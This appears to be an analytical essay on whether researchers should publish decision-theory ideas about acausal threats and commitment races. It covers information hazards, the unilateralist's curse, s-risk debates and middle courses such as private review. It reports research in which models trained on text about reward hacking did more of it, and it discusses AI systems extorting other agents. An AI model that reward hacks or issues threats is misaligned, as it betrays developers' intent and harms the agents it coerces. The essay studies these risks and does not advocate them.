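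One contributor to a later discussion with Dai did express the fear directly. He thought the biggest risk of work to improve the philosophical abilities of people and AI systems was that it would draw attention too early to information hazards, including some aspects of acausal interaction. For a time, AI systems might be smart enough to discover such ideas but not smart enough to handle them carefully. He suggested that this might be a reason to improve their philosophical competence suddenly, to keep that period short. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to say little about the subject, though he stated it publicly.

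The Center on Long-Term Risk is more open about its interest. JamesFaville, a LessWrong user who worked there, wrote that the problem of preventing threats motivates much of its research, and encouraged interested people to get in touch. Some of the resulting conversations are presumably private, but the organisation's researchers have published a good deal on threats and commitments.

### What the public record cannot show

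Of the three documented decisions to withhold something, only the removal of Roko's post was clearly motivated by fear that ideas from decision theory could do harm. Even then, Yudkowsky was suppressing one application of the theory, and the institute published his paper on the theory itself the same year. Salamon's remark might point to a second case, but only if the danger the institute checked for in TDT was its effects on agents rather than its usefulness to people building AI.

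This count covers only decisions that became public. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* observed that people hear about censorship when it fails and rarely when it succeeds. On Reddit, for example, moderators can remove a comment but leave it visible to its author, so most users never notice. If a researcher thought of a dangerous argument and told nobody, there would be no record of it. Roko's post may have become notorious because Yudkowsky handled it unusually badly.

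Soares wrote that MIRI's unpublished research approached the same sort of problem as its older work from new angles, and that people who were not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory would probably not be excited by it either. Some of the unpublished results could therefore bear on how agents should decide, although MIRI withheld them for other reasons.

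## Whether holding research back is worth its cost

Very little of the secrecy around decision theory comes from fear of the ideas themselves, but researchers could still have been not cautious enough. Whether to publish a new result about threats or commitments depends partly on what kind of harm it could do.

### What kind of hazard this is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted information hazards by what makes the information risky. Some consist of specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. *What are information hazards?*, an online introduction, quotes his account of two other types. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. An *attention hazard* can arise when someone points out how potent a piece of information is, even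 if it is already public.

Decision theory has few data hazards. Someone who wants to exploit a CDT agent needs data, above all the agent's source code, but would get it from a leak or a careless developer, not a philosophy paper. UDT's advice to act as though you had already made every commitment you would have wanted to make can be stated in one sentence, and an AI system that can rewrite itself might need nothing more. UDT was therefore an idea hazard in 2009, if it was a hazard at all. Now that language models can explain it on request, further discussion can only draw attention to it. A new argument, such as a way to threaten targets that know almost nothing about the threatener, would be an idea hazard.

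*We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a list concerned mainly with biological weapons, has three more categories that fit the subject:

- *Ideas that reach careless actors.* A system that binds itself too early, or pays a threatener that does not exist, does harm by mistake.
- *Information that later advances make dangerous.* Humans know too little about future AI systems to be good targets for acausal threats, but systems that can read each other's code may know enough.
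- *Idea inoculation*, in which a poor presentation leads people to dismiss a real risk. People who first heard of acausal reasoning through lurid accounts of Roko's argument may have dismissed commitment races along with it.

Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers only true information, while much of the harm feared here would come from false beliefs. An AI that concluded that rational agents always pay blackmailers would be wrong, and so would one that took a strong argument for committing as a reason to commit at once. Explaining a mistake can reduce the harm it does, but explaining a threat that really works doesn't make it less dangerous, so the case for silence is much stronger when the arguments are sound.

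### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five researchers independently think of the same harmful argument, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each publishes whenever she thinks it is safe, the argument stays private only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore about 67%. With ten researchers it is about 89%. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. It affects any group in which one member can decide for everyone, even if all the members are careful and mean well.

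A researcher who knows about the curse should trust her own judgment less. Suppose she starts out thinking that an argument is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that everyone judges correctly 80% of the time. She judges it safe, then learns that two colleagues have judged it harmful. The chance of those three judgments is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 if the argument is safe and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 if it is harmful, so the probability that it is safe falls to one in five. If four colleagues had judged it harmful, that probability would be below 2%.

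A researcher can learn much less from colleagues' silence about an argument than from their verdicts on it. They may have thought of the argument and decided to keep it quiet, or they may never have thought of it. The second will often be more likely in this field, since the researchers at the Singularity Institute did not find timeless decision theory even when they had hints and were looking for it.

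The curse can also work in reverse. Suppose a paper is useful and each of the five has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The table compares three ways they could decide.

| Rule | A harmful paper comes out | A useful paper stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them may publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| Any one of them may veto | 0.03% | 67% |

Staying silent whenever anyone objects amounts to the last rule, and it loses useful work as often as the first rule releases harmful work. The majority rule does best if both mistakes are about equally bad. If a harmful paper would do far more damage than a useful one would do good, a veto may still be better. These figures hold only if the five make their mistakes independently. If they all learned the subject from the same forum, they may make the same mistakes, and then a vote is no more reliable than one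 person's opinion.

Publishing is also much harder to reverse than waiting. A researcher who waits a year can still publish, but she can't retrieve a post once it is in the text that companies use to train models. This is a good reason to pause before publishing a new idea, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because advice may be of little use to developers who have already trained a system to bargain.

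### Text that changes behaviour

Recent evidence suggests that public writing could do harm even if an AI would have had the same ideas without it. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Anthropic's research on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Models that Anthropic trained on text describing reward hacking became noticeably more likely to do it. The post proposes that researchers think carefully before publishing descriptions of how AI systems might cause harm, particularly new and severe kinds of harm.

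If text about extortion has a similar effect, then a paper explaining why an AI would issue threats might make a model slightly more likely to issue them, even if the model already knew about the tactic. This is a better argument for restraint than the worry that the paper would give an AI an idea it could not have come up with itself.

But the same mechanism could make models safer, since text that describes good conduct may encourage it. When Claude Mythos 5 advised an agent to refuse a costly demand, it recalled Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for refusing. A literature that described only successful threats would be worse than one that also explained refusal. The result also may not carry over from reward hacking to extortion, because training can easily reinforce reward hacking but rarely gives an AI the opportunity to extort anyone. A laboratory could test whether it does.

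Some people want much broader secrecy. One LessWrong contributor argued that ideas about AI should stay in private conversations between trusted AI safety researchers, because a company such as OpenAI would only use them to build powerful systems sooner. This argument may apply to research on how neural networks work, but it has little bearing on decision theory, which machine learning engineers do not use to build systems.

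### The danger of early attention

Wei Dai once listed ways that making people and AI systems better at philosophy could do harm. One directly involves decision theory, because an AI with bad aims could use a better theory to take more power in this universe or cause more harm in others. He also feared that overconfident researchers would spread flawed philosophical methods, and that people might abandon socially useful beliefs, such as human equality, if they found the justifications weak. Philosophical reflection might also change people's values so gradually that they would no longer mind by the time they noticed.

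The contributor who feared early attention to acausal ideas was replying to this list. Dai's items seemed very weak to him, and reading them made him less worried. He feared the period in which AI systems can discover dangerous ideas but cannot yet handle them carefully, and he thought a sudden increase in philosophical competence might shorten that period.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that during this exposed period there is a 2% chance each month that an AI does something disastrous with such an idea. If the period lasts 24 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. Publicity that started the period six months sooner would raise the risk to 45%. Research that produced defences and so ended the period a year sooner would lower the risk from 38% to 22%. If one body of research did both, the period would last 18 months and the risk would be 30%, still lower than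 38%.

On these figures, the argument counts against publicity that comes before the defences, but not against work on the defences themselves. It also depends on the monthly risk being constant, which is doubtful because a weak system that falls for an imaginary threat can do little damage. If the risk during the extra six months at the start were only 0.2% a month, the total would rise from 38% to about 39%, and developers would have seen the mistake while they could still correct it.

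A sudden increase in competence would remove that chance to learn. Developers would have to trust a new ability they had hardly observed, in a subject where answers are hard to check. They also do not know how to produce such an increase. The best models already know what each decision theory recommends, but they are worse at judging philosophical arguments, and some cooperate with strangers because of a random similarity score. For ideas that are already public, the exposed period may therefore have begun, and keeping quiet about those ideas would do little to delay it.

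Others in the discussion were more optimistic than Dai. One thought that believing true things is almost always good, and that the supposed exceptions are mostly rare or contrived, like Roko's argument. He granted that people might drop a social norm because they could not see its purpose, but he judged the risks of philosophical progress "not overly serious" and the opportunities large. Another expected that learning more philosophy would make people less overconfident, because they would see how much they did not know.

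Dai answered that he thought the expected value was positive if people did the work carefully. He had assumed they would, but had become less certain because most of the people he could attract to the field might not be so careful. This is a serious problem for the optimists, because an average over all true beliefs is weak evidence about a subject singled out as a possible exception. It is also a problem for secrecy, because careless people can work in private too, where fewer colleagues will notice their mistakes.

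### What openness provides

Open discussion has corrected errors in this field. Some LessWrong users were considering whether people could promise now that a much richer future humanity would make generous deals with AI systems. Dai objected that such a commitment is just one agent yelling at another to do something the other doesn't want to do. DiGiovanni agreed, but asked how Dai could say so while endorsing UDT. Dai answered, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, though he still thought it better than any other specific approach. He added that if his future self followed UDT, it would be because that self thought it right, not because of any commitment.

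A reader who knew only Dai's posts from 2009 might have resolved to be updateless, as Kokotajlo did. The exchange gives that reader a reason to wait, and it happened because a critic could read Dai's views and point out an apparent inconsistency. Similarly, the writer who claimed in 2025 that superintelligent systems could easily solve commitment races withdrew much of the claim within four days. Private review can also catch errors, but only those the chosen reviewers can see.

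Secrecy hurts newcomers most, because they cannot judge a danger that nobody will describe to them. In biosecurity, the effort to prevent outbreaks of dangerous diseases, one critic complained that a large funder, Open Philanthropy, controlled all the work of building a community among effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. According to the critic, its staff were particularly cautious about information hazards and had little time, so newcomers could neither learn its reasoning in conversation nor criticise it. Junior people deferred to senior people without understanding their reasons, and the critic thought this could lead the community to misjudge the risks.

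This is one person's complaint about a different field, where details can help someone make a weapon. The case for secrecy is weaker in decision theory, and secrecy probably harms newcomers more, because the main evidence that an acausal threat is dangerous is an argument. Someone who can't read the argument can only decide whether to trust the warning, so she may fear a threat that doesn't work or dismiss one that does.

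Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. The ban on Roko's argument made it famous, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. This happens when people visibly remove something others have already seen, and a researcher who never mentions an idea avoids it. It is therefore better to decide whether to share an idea before publishing it, since removing it afterwards may be worse than leaving a weak argument up and answering it.

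Another argument for openness is that a capable AI would think of these ideas anyway. Many agents would probably arrive at something like updatelessness, at least in part, by fixing their own weaknesses. If so, secrecy can only delay the ideas, and the delay helps only if developers use it to prepare. The delay would also be short if AI systems could soon find new ideas on their own.

Another reason for openness is that some defences work only if the other party knows about them. These include refusing threats, adopting a surrogate goal and adding a renegotiation clause. Designers can still keep quiet about weaknesses that these defences do not yet cover.

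One effective altruist, discussing a subject that others were reluctant to raise, wrote that the community's caution and its reluctance to build models and argue about them had done more harm than good, and that it should change tactics. It is difficult to establish whether this is true of decision theory. Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni, Oesterheld and others have published at length on threats and commitments, so fear has not stopped people from publishing in the field. But if someone abandoned a useful idea out of caution, there would be no record of it. The field's small size also has other explanations, including the difficulty of the problems and the doubts of academic philosophers.

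### An argument over suffering risks

The dispute is sharpest over *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Such suffering could result from a powerful AI threatening to create it in order to extort someone, and some people avoid discussing this possibility in case a future system gets the idea from them. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends open discussion.

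The post's first argument is that ordinary threats take less effort and work better. A president told that vast numbers of simulated beings will be tortured unless he obeys will think the speaker is crazy and ignore the threat. A philosopher who cares about simulated beings also cares about her family, career and safety, which a threatener could target instead.

This argument is convincing when the target is human, but less so when the target is an AI system that its designers have taught to care about all suffering, including that of digital minds. Such a system might have no family or career to threaten, and the unusual threat may not take many resources to carry out. If a threatener with cheap computing stood to gain 10 units and would lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat, it would break even if about one target in a hundred gave in.

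The post also argues that a superintelligence will be far more capable than humans and won't need them to suggest making threats. It will have read the whole internet, and the idea is ancient. Religions have threatened people with eternal torment for millennia, and drug cartels and authoritarian governments threaten people's families. This answers the fear that a superintelligence will learn the basic idea of a threat from a forum post. It doesn't answer the timing argument, which concerns weaker systems that come earlier, or the finding that training text can change what a model is inclined to do.

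The post's last argument is that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem, and that it would be rash to rely on a few researchers' judgement when so much is uncertain. More people working on s-risks would pursue more varied strategies. This seems the best of the three arguments, because the defences against extortion are incomplete and some only work if they are public. But it supports open work on defences more strongly than open discussion of every possible threat.

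A commenter accepted that these arguments had merit but said they were not new and had plausible replies. He was unsure whether more openness would be good or bad, and would have kept roughly the current level of caution. He objected mainly that publishing a case for treating a possible hazard more casually, under an attention-grabbing title, was itself likely to be a unilateral act. He recommended first discussing one's doubts privately with people who were more worried, finding out how widely opinions varied, and then asking whether one's own case might be an instance of the unilateralist's curse. If the writer had not done this, he suggested withdrawing the post until more people had commented.

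He also pointed out a bias in public debate. People who worry that a subject is dangerous often can't argue their case without describing the danger, which they want to avoid. This limits what they can say, and readers may take their silence for a lack of arguments.

The writer replied that private conversations with a number of people had produced no persuasive counterargument, and invited more. An outsider cannot tell how much this shows without knowing who those people were. The commenter had asked the writer to consult the people most worried about the subject, and the agreement of friends who shared the writer's outlook would add little to the writer's own opinion. The commenter also did not say what someone should do if the worried people stay worried and still will not explain why, so his procedure could give them a veto.

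### Middle courses

A researcher can share a risky idea gradually instead of publishing at once or saying nothing. The effective altruist who thought caution had done harm still recommended thinking about a risky subject alone first, then discussing it with friends over an encrypted messaging service. If the discussion seems valuable and no strong reason for silence appears, the researcher would then contact more people privately, and finally publish. The effective altruist thought the important thing was to be willing to think about the subject at all. In the example of the five researchers, consulting the others and following the majority cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 67% to 6% and takes perhaps a few weeks.

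Private review works best when the reviewers start out disagreeing and have to give reasons. A researcher with a new argument about extortion could show it to someone who thinks acausal threats are nonsense, someone who fears them, and someone who knows how developers train models. If she publishes, she could describe the kinds of objections her reviewers raised without repeating any dangerous detail, so that readers could judge the review process even if they couldn't assess the danger itself.

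Another option is to let people read a post but make it harder for AI companies to collect. A commenter on the proposal to keep threat models private offered to look into limiting some posts to logged-in users on the software that runs LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum. Newcomers could still register and read them. This would probably block some automated collection, but it would fail as soon as someone quoted the post elsewhere. It suits text whose main danger is its effect on models in training, and it does little to stop a reader who means harm.

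A more ambitious scheme would reward researchers for staying quiet, since they now gain credit only by publishing. In the version that niplav and a co-author outlined in *niplav's Shortform*, a researcher who discovers a hazard writes a description of it, the longer the better, and computes a cryptographic code from the text. The code reveals nothing useful about the description, but anyone who later sees the description can check that the two match, so the researcher could prove that she had the idea first. The two writers thought the scheme's disadvantages probably outweighed its advantages in biosecurity, but that the reverse was true for research that makes AI more capable.

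Rewarding people for withholding dangerous ideas would work poorly in decision theory. Somebody would have to judge whether each idea was dangerous, and there is no agreed way to do that for arguments about acausal threats. The reward might also encourage people to look for such arguments, and thinking about them has already caused distress.

Researchers who notice a new weakness in how agents bargain could also look for a remedy before describing the weakness, then publish the two together. Computer security researchers often do something similar when they give a company time to fix a flaw before revealing it. The comparison is imperfect because a company can fix its own software, but nobody controls how every AI system reasons. Several remedies would also reveal the weakness, since it is hard to explain a surrogate goal without explaining the threat it deflects. Even so, a system that learns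 of both at once is better off than one that learns only of the threat, and a developer who reads the paper knows what to test for.

What to withhold then depends on the idea. A critic of a general rule for handling hazards usefully suggested first asking exactly what one might say, to whom and in what context. He thinks someone has probably already proposed the ideas that will transform AI, and that they have not yet caught on. For such ideas, the choice of audience and emphasis matters more than whether to publish. A technical paper on why commitment races go wrong, written for people who train bargaining systems, has a clear use. A vivid story for a general audience about a particular being that tortures those who disobey it gives designers almost nothing to work with and may frighten some readers.
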